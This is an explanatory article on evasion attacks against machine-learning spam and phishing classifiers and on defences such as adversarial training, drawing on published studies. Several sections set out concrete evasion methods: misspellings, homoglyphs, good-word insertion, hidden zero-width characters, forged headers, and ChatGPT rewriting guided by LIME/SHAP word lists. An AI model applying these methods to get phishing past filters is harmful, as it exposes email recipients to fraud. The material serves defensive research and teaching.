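# Adversarial training and feature squeezing as defences for email classifiers against evasion attacks

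## How does an email classifier work, and how can a sender evade it?

An email classifier sorts incoming messages into legitimate and unwanted mail. Unwanted mail is mostly spam, meaning unsolicited bulk advertising, and phishing, in which the sender impersonates someone the reader trusts to obtain money, passwords or other information. Most current classifiers are built with machine learning. Engineers collect emails that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers so that its outputs match the labels as often as possible.

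The numbers a classifier learns stay fixed once training ends, and a sender can look for wordings that it mislabels. In an evasion attack, the sender changes a message before sending it so that the trained classifier mislabels it but a human reader still understands it as intended. The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates evasion from poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model before deployment.

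Researchers use two main methods to make text classifiers harder to evade. Adversarial training adds altered emails, with their true labels, to the training data. Feature squeezing simplifies each incoming message before classification, so that many variants of a text become identical.

A mail provider can check the sending server, links and attachments as well as the wording. But the threat model of *CyberCane* (2026), a phishing detection system, assumes an attacker who registers lookalike domains that pass the standard sender-authentication checks and hosts links on legitimate file-sharing services, where blocklists don't catch them. Detecting such an attacker depends heavily on the text, and providers keep adding models that analyse it. Google's December 2024 post *Email scams surge over the holiday* reports that a language model trained on phishing, malware and spam blocks 20% more spam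 than Gmail did before.

### A score and a threshold

A classifier turns an email into a single number, the score, and sends the email to the spam folder if the score is above a threshold. In the simplest design, a linear filter, each known word has a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in phishing and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The score *s* is the sum of the weights of the words in the email plus a constant called the bias. The formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) converts the score into the probability that the email is phishing, so a score of zero gives a probability of 0.5.

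The filter below is invented, with a vocabulary of five words. Real linear filters differ from it mainly in size.

| Word | verify | account | urgent | regards | meeting | any other word | bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +1.6 | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.7 | −1.1 | 0 | −1.5 |

The phishing email "Urgent verify account regards" has a score of 0.9 + 1.6 + 1.2 − 0.7 − 1.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. The filter blocks it because the threshold is 0.5. Suppose the sender changes "verify" to "verfiy", a misspelling that a human reader would hardly notice. The filter has no weight for "verfiy", so the score loses the 1.6 and falls to −0.1. The probability drops to 0.475, and the email passes.

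Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch the misspelled version, but it would also flag a legitimate note from the finance department that reads "Urgent account regards". The filter treats an unknown word as if it were missing, so both emails score −0.1 and no threshold can separate them.

An organisation sets the threshold by deciding how much legitimate mail it is willing to lose. *CyberCane* formalises this as a budget, setting the threshold so that no more than 0.5%, 1% or 2% of legitimate emails score above it. The organisation usually has to estimate that threshold on a public collection of emails, because it starts with little labelled mail of its own. The share of its own legitimate emails that score above the threshold can therefore exceed the budget.

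### Turning text into numbers

How much damage a misspelling does depends on how the classifier represents text, and there are three common ways.

The oldest way to turn an email into numbers is to count its words. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives rarer words more weight by multiplying the number of times a word occurs in the email by the natural logarithm of *N*/*n*, where *N* is the number of emails in the training collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 emails, a word found in 5,000 of them gets a factor of about 0.7, and a word found in 100 gets about 4.6. Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) built a typical example in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*. Its vocabulary holds at most 20,000 terms, which are single words and pairs of adjacent words. A logistic regression, which uses the toy filter's formula with more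 weights, produces the score. Training took under 90 seconds. Terms outside the vocabulary add nothing to the score, just as the misspelling "verfiy" added nothing in the toy filter.

BERT-type models are neural networks that developers first train on large amounts of general text. They split words into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word may be a single piece, while an unfamiliar one breaks into several: "verfiy" might become "ver", "fi" and "y". Each piece has an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it. The network's layers adjust each embedding using the surrounding pieces, and a final layer computes the score. Such a model can process any word, but the embeddings of a misspelled word's pieces have little connection to the original word. Context could compensate for this, but it did not visibly do so in Ahmed and Pourmoafi's tests, where DistilBERT, a compact version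 of BERT, had about the same accuracy under attack as the word-count model, roughly 64%.

The third option starts from characters. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, describe a Google system that takes up to 16 characters of each word and writes each character's code as 24 binary digits. A small network compresses the resulting 384 numbers per word to 256. It was trained on pairs of variants of the same word, many with artificial typos, so that "verify" and "verfiy" should get similar numbers. Word look-up tables and word pieces lack this property, which is useful even without attackers because ordinary text contains typos. Bursztein and colleagues cite typo rates of 16% to 19% in ordinary search queries, and much higher rates among spammers. Google (2023) reported that when Gmail replaced its previous text representation with this one, the spam detection rate rose by 38%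 and the false-positive rate fell by 19.4%. These are company figures for all spam, so they do not isolate the effect on deliberate misspelling.

### Measuring performance

Phishing recall and the false-positive rate measure how well a filter works for its users. Recall is the share of phishing emails that the classifier catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate emails that it flags as phishing. Raising the threshold means the classifier flags fewer legitimate emails but misses more phishing.

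Because most mail is legitimate, even a small false-positive rate can flag many legitimate emails. On unaltered test mail, Ahmed and Pourmoafi's TF-IDF model had a phishing recall of 98.73% and a false-positive rate of 1.57%. At these rates, in their hypothetical organisation that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1,000 of them phishing, the model would catch about 987 phishing emails and flag about 770 legitimate ones every day.

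Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered emails that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after the attacker has altered them, and the attack success rate is the share of initially correct classifications that the attack overturns. In one run in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), the classifier mislabelled 55 of 498 emails before any attack, so the attack software skipped those. It attacked the other 443 and overturned the classification of 25. Clean accuracy was therefore 443/498 (88.96%), accuracy under attack was 418/498 (83.94%), and the attack success rate was 25/443 (5.64%).

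Accuracy under attack and attack success rate can give different impressions of the same defence, and the success rate is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy. In two further runs, the accuracies under attack were similar, at 32.9% and 27.1%, but the attack success rates were 30.5% and 57.3%. In the run with the lower success rate, the classifier had mislabelled 262 of the 498 emails before the attack, so the attack had fewer correct answers to overturn.

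Accuracy under attack also doesn't show which kind of email the classifier got wrong. Ahmed and Pourmoafi tested on 275 altered emails, of which 163 were phishing and 112 were legitimate. A phisher gains nothing when a legitimate email is flagged, so the relevant measure of evasion is the share of altered phishing emails that the classifier still catches (phishing recall).

### What the attacker knows and can do

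A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, what access they have and which changes they are allowed to make. Results for the same classifier can differ widely between threat models.

NIST distinguishes attacks by how much the attacker knows. White-box attackers have full knowledge of the model and its training data, black-box attackers have little or none, and grey-box attackers fall in between. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but testing against them shows how a system performs in the worst case. Black-box attackers learn about the model by submitting messages and observing the outcome. Some studies let them see the classifier's score, while others show them only the final label. The label alone is closer to what a spammer can learn by opening an account with the provider and checking which test messages reach the inbox.

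An attacker who can see the classifier's scores can easily find which words to change. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) use the replace-one score, which measures how far the output drops when each word in turn is replaced with an unknown token. In the toy email, replacing "verify" lowers the probability by 0.34, "account" by 0.24 and "urgent" by 0.17, while replacing "regards" raises it by 0.08. The attacker would therefore start with "verify". This method takes one query per word, which Hotoğlu and colleagues consider impractical for a sender who wants to stay unnoticed. They propose scoring each word once on its own and keeping the results in a dictionary for all later emails.

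Published query counts vary enormously and are hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker achieved with them. According to NIST, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The run with 25 successes described above took about 1,140 queries per email, for messages that averaged 43 words. A phisher would have to repeat that process for every target who gets a different text, but would need to do it only once to send the same text to a million people.

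An attacker can also evade a filter with few or no queries to it. The attacker trains a substitute classifier, uses full knowledge of that model to craft emails that evade it, and sends them to the real filter, hoping that similar models make similar mistakes. Researchers used such a substitute to evade the email protection system of the security company Proofpoint. NIST lists this as a demonstration rather than a criminal attack.

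Criminals may not need such elaborate methods. NIST also describes an investigation of a commercial detector for phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images and showed no sign of mathematical optimisation. This evidence comes from web pages, but there is no obvious reason why email senders would need to work harder.

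The remaining part of a threat model specifies which changes the attacker may make and what each one costs. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026), a study of phishing websites, assigns a cost to every change and gives the attacker a total budget, so evasion becomes a search for the lowest-cost way to change the classifier's verdict from "phishing" to "legitimate". Studies of email text more often cap the share of characters or words that may change. Hotoğlu and colleagues, for instance, alter between 10% and 50% of the characters in selected words, or between 1% and 5% of the words.

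### The message still has to work

An image altered to fool a classifier only has to remain recognisable to a person, but an altered phishing email must still work as an attack. *Towards Adversarial Phishing Detection* (Panum, Hageman and colleagues, 2020) derives three requirements for this from a survey of definitions: the attack must be cheap enough to repeat at scale, impersonate someone credible, and induce the recipient to act. A successful evasion must meet all three and also get past the detector.

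Here, a perturbation means a change to an email's text that keeps its meaning and purpose for the human reader. Many attacks in the research literature would fail this test. The word-level attacks of Hotoğlu and colleagues, for example, include deleting important words and replacing words with their antonyms. An email that asks the reader to ignore an account instead of verifying it may well fool the filter, but it is no longer phishing. Counting such attacks as successful overstates the danger.

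The altered text must also reach the reader intact, and mail servers and mail programs convert, strip or render characters in their own ways. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports a test of whether invisible changes to text messages survive delivery and display on a phone. One kind, which uses a control character that reverses the direction of writing, did not survive, and the study excluded it from its realistic threat model.

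Senders can also use formatting to evade a classifier, because the text a program extracts from an email can differ from the text on the screen. *Too salty to handle*, a 2025 analysis by Cisco's security research group Talos, documents real cases. One phishing email impersonating an American health insurer contained the invisible phrase "FOUR yummy soup recipes just for you!". Another displayed English text but hid French words, which misled Microsoft's language detection. In a third, the sender put zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, between the letters of the brand name Norton LifeLock. Most email parsers still register these characters, so the text no longer matches the brand name.

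### Perturbation families

Changes that work by the same mechanism form a perturbation family. Applied to the toy email, the five main ones look like this:

| Family | Example | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | "verify" becomes "verfiy" | −0.1 | 0.475 |
| Word substitutions | "verify" becomes "confirm" | −0.1 | 0.475 |
| Encoding changes | the Latin "e" in "verify" becomes a Cyrillic one | −0.1 | 0.475 |
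| Inserted text | the sender adds "meeting" | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Whole rewriting | "Please confirm your details today" | −1.5 | 0.18 |

A sender can hide the word "verify" from a filter that matches only whole words by swapping two letters, using a synonym, or substituting a homoglyph (a character that looks like another but has a different code). A spelling corrector can turn "verfiy" back into "verify", and a table of lookalike characters can replace a Cyrillic letter with the Latin one it resembles. Neither can undo a synonym such as "confirm", because it is a correctly spelled English word.

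A sender can also leave the suspicious words in place and add words with negative weights. Adding "meeting" once lowers the score only to 0.4, which is still above zero, but also replacing "urgent" with a synonym lowers it to −0.5. Hidden formatting makes insertion very easy, because the reader never sees the added words. Rewriting the whole email used to take the most work, because somebody had to compose each new version, but language models can now write them.

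### Attacks that know the defence

A static attack is one the attacker prepared without taking the defence into account. The 275 altered emails in Ahmed and Pourmoafi's study are an example, because other researchers published them in 2023, before the two classifiers being tested existed. An adaptive attack targets the classifier and its defence together.

Suppose the owner of the toy filter installs a spelling corrector. It changes "verfiy" back to "verify", the score returns to 1.5, and the defence looks perfect against the old attack. But a sender who knows about the corrector writes "confirm" instead and gets through. According to NIST, the field has a history of testing defences against weak attackers and publishing them, after which stronger attacks break them. NIST therefore asks for tests against strong adaptive attacks.

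### Origins in spam filtering

The idea of an opponent who responds to the classifier entered the field through work on spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the filter and the spammer as two players in a game. The spammer earns a fixed amount for each email that gets through and incurs a cost for each change, so disguising an email is worthwhile only if a successful disguise costs less than the gain. Dalvi and colleagues remark that a spammer will not edit a message so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. In the toy example, the spammer has to lower the score by 1.5 points, and changing the single word "verify" lowers it by 1.6.

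To account for a spammer's possible changes to an incoming message *x′*, the adversary-aware filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that a rational spammer would have turned into exactly *x′*. It uses this sum in place of the ordinary probability of seeing *x′* as spam. On a collection of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate emails, a standard filter missed 94 spam messages when they were unaltered. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words, and 408 when the spammer could replace up to 20 words with synonyms. In the setting with the mildest penalty for false positives, the adversary-aware filter missed 93 spam messages under the word-adding attack and 164 under the synonym attack, with at most one false positive.

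These figures rest on the generous assumption that each side knows the other's costs and that the filter knows the spammer's strategy. The experiment also included a repeated game, in which the filter and spammer took turns adapting over many rounds without ever settling. Words that the spammer overused stopped counting as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammer dropped them, and two rounds later they were useful again.

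Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that attackers have perfect knowledge of a filter and studied attackers who must learn about it through queries. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes, which derives each word's weight directly from its frequency in spam and in legitimate mail. The other used maximum entropy, which is another name for logistic regression. They fixed the false-positive rate at 10%, a high figure that they attributed partly to mistakes in the users' labels, and counted how many "good" words a spammer must add to get half of the blocked spam through.

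| Attack | Naive Bayes: words added (queries) | Maximum entropy: words added (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, word list from public texts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Active, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Active, best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The active attacks need only the filter's labels. The attacker first constructs a message that the filter barely blocks, then tries adding dictionary words one at a time. Any word that gets the message into the inbox is a good word. With the toy filter, the attacker could start with "verify account meeting", which scores 0.2. Adding "regards" lowers the score to −0.5, so "regards" goes on the list of good words. Because the list works for every later email, Lowd and Meek argue that 100,000 queries would be reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter. They add that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter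 protects only 1,000 accounts.

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but it was easier to beat with queries, probably because it gave many features large negative weights. An attacker needs fewer words with such weights to disguise spam. The filter's most negative word alone supplied 63% of what a typical blocked message needed to pass, against 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter with a setting that keeps weights small, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

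The only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective was retraining the filter on spam that already contained the good words. Before retraining, the active attacks cut the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and almost 100%. Afterwards, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks, whether or not it had been altered. How long that lasts depends on whether the spammer or the filter adapts faster, and they wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that it is the filter.

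## How much does evasion hurt phishing detectors that have no defence?

Published losses for undefended phishing detectors range from almost nothing to total failure. In *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors* (2026), a detector that caught 99.70% of phishing emails still caught 99.00% after the attacker added text to the end of each one. In their master's thesis, *Robustness Analysis of a Multi-Component Phishing Detection Model*, Denis and Meurant (2025) ran a standard attack tool on ten phishing emails and got all ten past a text classifier. This range probably depends more on how researchers build the test than on how strong the detector is.

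### A public set of altered emails

*Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection Models* (Gholampour and Verma, 2023) introduced the 275 altered emails on which Ahmed and Pourmoafi later tested their two classifiers. Gholampour and Verma altered the emails with four attacks from TextAttack, an open-source library. Each attack ranks words by how much they affect a target classifier's output and changes the highest-ranked words first. TextFooler and PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) substitute synonyms, BAE uses a language model to find replacements that fit the sentence, and DeepWordBug makes small spelling errors. Gholampour and Verma also released 5,000 computer-generated phishing emails that were not altered to evade a classifier.

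These attacks alter each email to exploit the weaknesses of one classifier. Ahmed and Pourmoafi's test therefore measures how well the alterations work against models the attack software never queried.

### Errors on phishing and on legitimate mail

Ahmed and Pourmoafi assembled 82,255 emails, 52% of them phishing, from six public collections. This was about fourteen times as many emails as Gholampour and Verma had used for training. They trained on four-fifths of the emails and kept the rest to test performance on mail from the same collections, but hardware limits restricted DistilBERT to 50,000 of the training emails. In the table below, legitimate recall is the share of legitimate emails that the classifier lets through, or 100% minus the false-positive rate.

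| Classifier | Test emails | Accuracy | Phishing recall | Legitimate recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Familiar | 98.59% | 98.73% | 98.43% |
| TF-IDF | Synthetic phishing | 85.04% | 85.04% | – |
| TF-IDF | Altered | 64.00% | 87.12% | 30.36% |
| DistilBERT | Familiar | 99.04% | 98.78% | 99.32% |
| DistilBERT | Synthetic phishing | 88.98% | 88.98% | – |
| DistilBERT | Altered | 63.64% | 90.80% | 24.11% |

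Accuracy fell to about 64% on the altered emails, but most of the errors were false alarms. The TF-IDF model made 99 errors, flagging 78 legitimate emails and missing 21 phishing emails. DistilBERT made 100 errors, of which 85 were false alarms. Both classifiers flagged at least 80% of the emails. A filter that flagged every email would have been 59% accurate, so an accuracy of 64% is very weak evidence about the effect of evasion.

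A phisher would benefit from the 21 phishing emails that the TF-IDF model missed and the 15 that DistilBERT missed. In Ahmed and Pourmoafi's hypothetical organisation, which receives 1,000 phishing emails a day, the TF-IDF model would miss about 129 of them instead of 13, and DistilBERT about 92 instead of 12. The test set has only 163 phishing emails, which gives each recall figure a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the test can't show that DistilBERT is more robust.

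Ahmed and Pourmoafi warn that so many false alarms could overwhelm an organisation's security staff. A phisher can't control the emails that colleagues and customers send, so the warning applies only if the organisation's ordinary mail happens to resemble the legitimate emails in the test set.

### The effect of unfamiliar mail

Some of the loss may have nothing to do with the alterations, because the altered emails came from a separate collection. Let *A* be a classifier's recall on familiar mail, *B* its recall on the test emails before anyone altered them, and *C* its recall on the altered versions. The total loss then splits into two parts:

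*A* − *C* = (*A* − *B*) + (*B* − *C*)

The first part is the performance lost because the mail comes from a new source, and the second is the performance lost because of the attack. Ahmed and Pourmoafi measured *A* and *C* but not *B*, so nobody can tell from their results how large each part is.

Both classifiers missed a larger share of the unaltered synthetic phishing emails than of the altered phishing emails. If the originals of the altered emails were as hard to recognise as the synthetic ones, the attack did not reduce recall. This is only a possibility, because the synthetic emails may well differ from those originals. The attack's own effect on the TF-IDF model's phishing recall could plausibly be anywhere from zero to the full 11.6 points.

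The synthetic set contains no legitimate mail, so it can't explain the false alarms. Other studies suggest, though, that email from a new source can greatly reduce a detector's performance. Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025) found that phishing detectors performed much worse on E-PhishLLM, a new collection of emails, than on existing benchmarks.

Denis and Meurant found that their text classifier had learned to treat the name "Geraldine" as a sign of legitimate mail. The name came from about 40 issues of a cookery newsletter, "La Cuisine de Geraldine", in the advertising emails they had added to their data, so it is useless as a cue on mail from anyone else's inbox.

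The alterations could also have caused false alarms directly. By default, TextAttack tries to flip any correct label, so it tries to make a legitimate email look more like phishing. Odd synonyms and misspellings may also look suspicious in themselves. Running both classifiers on the 112 legitimate originals would show how much of the loss comes from the alterations.

### Attacks guided by explanation tools

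Denis and Meurant gave their attacker much more information. They rebuilt D-Fence, a published detector that scores an email's structure (its headers and HTML), text and links separately, then uses another classifier to combine the three scores into a verdict. They used two explanation tools to find out what each component relied on. LIME varies an email slightly and fits a simple model to the resulting scores, which gives each word an approximate weight. SHAP estimates a feature's average effect on the score across many combinations of the other features.

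All the attacks tried to make phishing look legitimate:

| Component | Attack | Number tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Remove the dots from the Message-ID's domain | 100 | 6% |
| Structure | The same, with seven Received headers | 100 | 34% |
| Text | TextFooler | 10 | 100% |
| Text | ChatGPT rewrites without guidance | 10 | 0% |
| Text | ChatGPT rewrites with LIME's word list, three rounds | 10 | 100% |
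| Text | ChatGPT rewrites with SHAP's word list, two rounds | 10 | 90% |
| Text | ChatGPT rewrites with one SHAP list for all emails, two rounds | 10 | 80% |
| Links | Shorten the link | 89 | 13% |
| Links | Send it through a trusted redirection service | 100 | 3% |
| Links | Shorten and redirect it | 100 | 30% |
| Links | Shorten and redirect it, with a tailored domain | 100 | 100% |

The structure attacks exploit two header fields. The Message-ID identifies an email, and each mail server that handles the email adds a Received line. The classifier had learned that legitimate emails tend to have more Received lines and fewer dots in the Message-ID's domain. Denis and Meurant forged both fields in a real email, and Gmail delivered it to the inbox. For the most successful link attack, they only simulated the web addresses. A phisher would also have to register a suitable domain and set up the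 redirection, which would not be difficult.

In the guided text attacks, ChatGPT received a list of the words that most influenced the score and rewrote the email to avoid the suspicious ones. The first round with LIME had almost no effect, but four of the ten emails evaded the classifier after the second round, and all ten did after the third.

The attack with a single SHAP list resembles the good-word attacks of 2005. Denis and Meurant compiled the list from 1,000 other emails and reused it to attack all ten emails. Removing typical phishing words got one email past the detector, and a second round using typical legitimate words raised the total to eight.

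These emails may not all still work as phishing. TextFooler changed "Dear" to "Pumpkin" in one email and "Account" to the French "Compte", which would make many readers suspicious. ChatGPT's versions were fluent, but one lost its instruction to click. The original, a fake alert from the American financial company USAA, told the reader to "Click below to view secured Message". After two rounds of rewriting, it read "Kindly refer to the information provided further down for more details", and its phishing probability had fallen from 0.991 to 0.001. Denis and Meurant judged the quality of the rewritten emails informally themselves and did not test them on readers.

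Denis and Meurant also never attacked the complete detector. The combining classifier relied most heavily on the structure component, which was the hardest to evade, so an email that fools the text component could still end up in the spam folder. They call attacking all the components together a key next step.

### Why the losses differ

TextFooler evaded the Louvain text classifier every time, yet Ahmed and Pourmoafi's classifiers caught about nine in ten phishing emails from a set made partly with the same tool. The most likely reason is that the Louvain emails were tested on the classifier they were made to evade, while the others were made against a different one. TextFooler stops as soon as the target classifier's label changes, and seven of the ten Louvain emails ended with a phishing probability between 0.40 and 0.50, just under the threshold. A classifier with slightly different weights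 might have caught them. A threshold of 0.4 would have caught all seven, but an attacker who knew about it could let the tool run for longer. The emails that ChatGPT rewrote with LIME's help all scored 0.135 or below, which leaves a wider margin if another classifier scores them higher. Denis and Meurant did not test them on another classifier.

TextFooler changed 11.23% of the words in the Louvain emails on average and needed about 1,161 queries per email. Some of the ten attacks might have failed under a strict limit on the share of words it could change.

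The damage to a detector also depends on how the email is altered. In *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, adding text to the end of an email lowered detection by 0.7 percentage points, adding text to the beginning lowered it by 3.8, and rewriting the email with a language model lowered it by 11.7. Ampel, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared changes to characters, words and sentences, and mixtures of these, in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Phishing Email Detection Systems*. They found that widely used detectors were not robust to specific types of change, and they advise organisations to combine several layers of protection.

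Studies also differ in which emails they alter. Denis and Meurant altered only phishing emails, as did *Every Character Counts* (2025), which used DeepWordBug. Every additional error in these two studies is therefore a phishing email that gets through, whereas the additional errors in Gholampour and Verma's mixed set can also include legitimate emails flagged as phishing.

Some of the most striking figures are unreliable because the samples are small. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%, so the Louvain results don't establish whether LIME guides an attack better than SHAP. They also don't establish that unguided rewriting is harmless, because a test with ten emails would record no successes 29% of the time even if each rewritten email had an 11.7% chance of getting through.

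### When the attack is too weak

A small loss can also mean that the researchers' attack was weak. The clearest example comes from a position paper on phishing detection by Panum and colleagues, who examined 18 detection methods, 16 for websites and two for email. Their experiments tested detectors that compare the appearance of web pages and did not measure any loss on email text.

One of these detectors, WhiteNet, is a neural network that compares a screenshot with the appearance of known websites. Its developers had reported that tiny changes to the pixels reduced its accuracy from 81% to roughly 63–65%, a mild loss by the standards of image recognition. Panum and colleagues doubted this, so they built their own copy and trained it on 37,043 websites.

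WhiteNet learns from groups of three screenshots, and the choice of groups affects how well an attacker can calculate which pixels to change. Panum and colleagues generated their attacks with larger batches of screenshots, which they think gave them better groups and therefore stronger attacks. With pixel changes of the same maximum size, the accuracy of their copy fell from 87.8% to 24.6%. WhiteNet's developers had reported 71–73% accuracy under attack after adversarial training, but when Panum and colleagues trained their copy this way, it reached 30.8%.

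## How does adversarial training work on email text?

Lowd and Meek used an early form of adversarial training when they retrained their filters on spam that contained good words. Later methods differ mainly in how they find altered emails and how often they search for new ones.

### The objective

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is about an email. A common choice is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The toy filter gives "Urgent verify account regards" a phishing probability of 0.82, so the loss is 0.20. When the sender misspells "verify", the probability falls to 0.475 and the loss rises to 0.74. Ordinary training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss.

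Adversarial training minimises the loss on the most damaging version of each email instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out this objective for image classifiers. With an email in place of the image, it is:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *x′* in *S*(*x*) of *L*(*θ*, *x′*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is an email, *y* is its true label, and *S*(*x*) is the set of versions that the attacker may send, including the original. *L* is the loss of a classifier whose internal numbers are *θ*. The inner maximum represents the attack, in which the attacker picks the version with the highest loss. E is the average of that loss over all emails the classifier might receive, which engineers estimate from the training emails. The outer minimum represents the training, which adjusts *θ* to make that average as low as possible.

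With a threshold of 0.5, no version of an email in *S*(*x*) can evade the classifier if the worst-case loss is below −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. This guarantee covers only the changes in *S*(*x*), so a classifier trained against misspellings may still fail against synonyms. It also depends on finding the true maximum, because a weak search makes the worst-case loss look lower than it is.

### Spreading the weight over more words

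Suppose the attacker can hide any one word from the toy filter, for example by misspelling it. The most damaging word to hide is always the one with the largest positive weight, which is "verify" at 1.6. The filter's three positive weights total 3.7. If that total stays the same, the best defence is to divide it equally, so that hiding any one word lowers the score by only about 1.23.

| Email | Original weights: score (probability) | Equal weights: score (probability) |
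|---|---|---|
| "Urgent verify account regards" | 1.5 (0.82) | 1.5 (0.82) |
| The same, after the worst loss of one word | −0.1 (0.475) | 0.27 (0.57) |
| The same, after the worst loss of two words | −1.3 (0.21) | −0.97 (0.28) |
| Legitimate note: "Urgent account regards" | −0.1 (0.475) | 0.27 (0.57) |

With equal weights, the filter still catches the email after the sender hides any one of the three words. The worst-case loss falls from 0.74 to 0.57, below the limit of 0.69. A sender who hides two words still gets through, because the training didn't include that case. The filter also now flags the finance department's legitimate note, a small example of how robustness can cause false positives on ordinary mail.

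Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, turned this idea into a training method. They treat training as a game in which one player chooses a linear filter's weights and the other deletes up to *K* features, such as words, from each email, picking those that contribute most to the correct answer. The filter is a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss is the amount by which the score falls short of 1 on the correct side. Hiding "verify" from the toy filter gives a loss of 1.1 with the original weights, while hiding any of the three words gives a loss of 0.73 with equal weights. They also add a penalty for large weights, as standard support vector machines do.

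Globerson and Roweis proved that the whole game reduces to a single quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly. However, this program is much larger than the one for an ordinary support vector machine, which has about as many variables as there are emails and words combined. In the robust version, the number of variables is a multiple of the number of emails times the number of words. With 1,000 emails and 1,000 words, it has millions of variables instead of about 2,000, and they considered this roughly the practical limit.

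The two researchers tested the method on two spam collections. One had 4,601 emails and 57 terms, and the other had 5,000 emails from one researcher's mailbox and 185 terms. They trained on only 50 emails at a time and deleted up to 50 terms from the test emails. On the first collection, the robust filter made fewer errors than an ordinary support vector machine even when no terms were deleted, perhaps because the latter overfitted such a small training set. On the second, the robust filter did better until about 20 terms were missing, after which both filters did no better than always guessing the more common class. Nobody chose the deletions to defeat the filter being tested, so these tests are closer to accidental data loss than to an attack.

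### Why the search is hard for text

Each word adds a fixed amount to a linear filter's score, so Globerson and Roweis could find the exact worst-case deletion by sorting the words by their contribution. In a BERT-type model, the effect of one word depends on the others, so changing the two most influential words may do less damage than changing some other pair.

Image researchers have a similar problem, but they can use the gradient, which gives how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Whenever the total change exceeds the limit, PGD moves back to the nearest allowed image. Mądry and colleagues started this search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses for each image were close together, which suggests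 that even a few runs come near the worst case.

Words can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps. A sender can replace "verify" with "confirm", but no word lies 1% of the way between them. Checking every combination of substitutions is also infeasible. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) state that under a synonym attack, a text of *N* words with *M* possible substitutes for each has (*M* + 1)^*N* − 1 altered versions. With three substitutes per word, the four-word toy email has 255 altered versions. A 43-word email with ten substitutes per word has about 6 × 10^44.

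Attack tools therefore take shortcuts, such as TextFooler's word ranking, but producing a single altered text can still require running the model tens of thousands of times. These tools find a damaging version of the text but not necessarily the worst one, so training on it does not provide the guarantee that comes with the objective. Some researchers avoid the search by training on a provable upper bound for the loss over all allowed substitutions. Most work on email instead uses one of three approximate procedures.

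### Altering the emails once

The simplest procedure has three steps:

1. Select some of the training emails and alter them.
2. Add the altered copies to the originals, with their true labels.
3. Train the classifier on the combined set.

*Every Character Counts* used adversarial training on three small neural networks that read emails character by character. It took 40% of the phishing emails in the training set and changed 20% of the characters in each, using DeepWordBug's four operations: swapping, substituting, deleting and inserting characters. That is 300 changes in a 1,500-character email, the longest the networks accept. The test attacks were milder, changing at most 10% of the characters.

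All the altered emails in that training set were phishing, so a network could learn that garbled text means phishing without getting any better at recognising the original message. It would then catch altered phishing emails but might also flag a customer's badly typed complaint. Altering legitimate emails in the same way would remove this shortcut, and testing on garbled legitimate emails would show whether the networks had learned it.

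The other weakness is that the altered emails become outdated as the classifier changes. Suppose the altered emails in the toy filter's training set all misspell "verify". Training might reduce that word's weight to 0.4 and raise "account" to 2.0 and "urgent" to 1.3. The filter then catches the phishing email with "verify" misspelled, giving it a score of 1.1. But the filter now relies more on "account", so if the sender misspells that word instead, the score drops to −0.5 and the email passes.

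### New attacks in every round

A defender can deal with this by attacking the new classifier and training again. A second round with "account" misspelled would tend to shift some of the toy filter's weight back, and further rounds would bring the weights closer together.

*Catch Me If You Can*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, uses this procedure for phishing emails. Several attacker models generate altered emails that exploit the current weaknesses of a BERT classifier. The altered emails that the classifier mislabels are added to the training data, and the classifier trains on the original and altered emails before the next round begins. The paper uses several attackers because a classifier can overfit to one. If every altered email came from the same synonym tool, for instance, the classifier might learn that tool's odd word choices and still miss another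 tool's.

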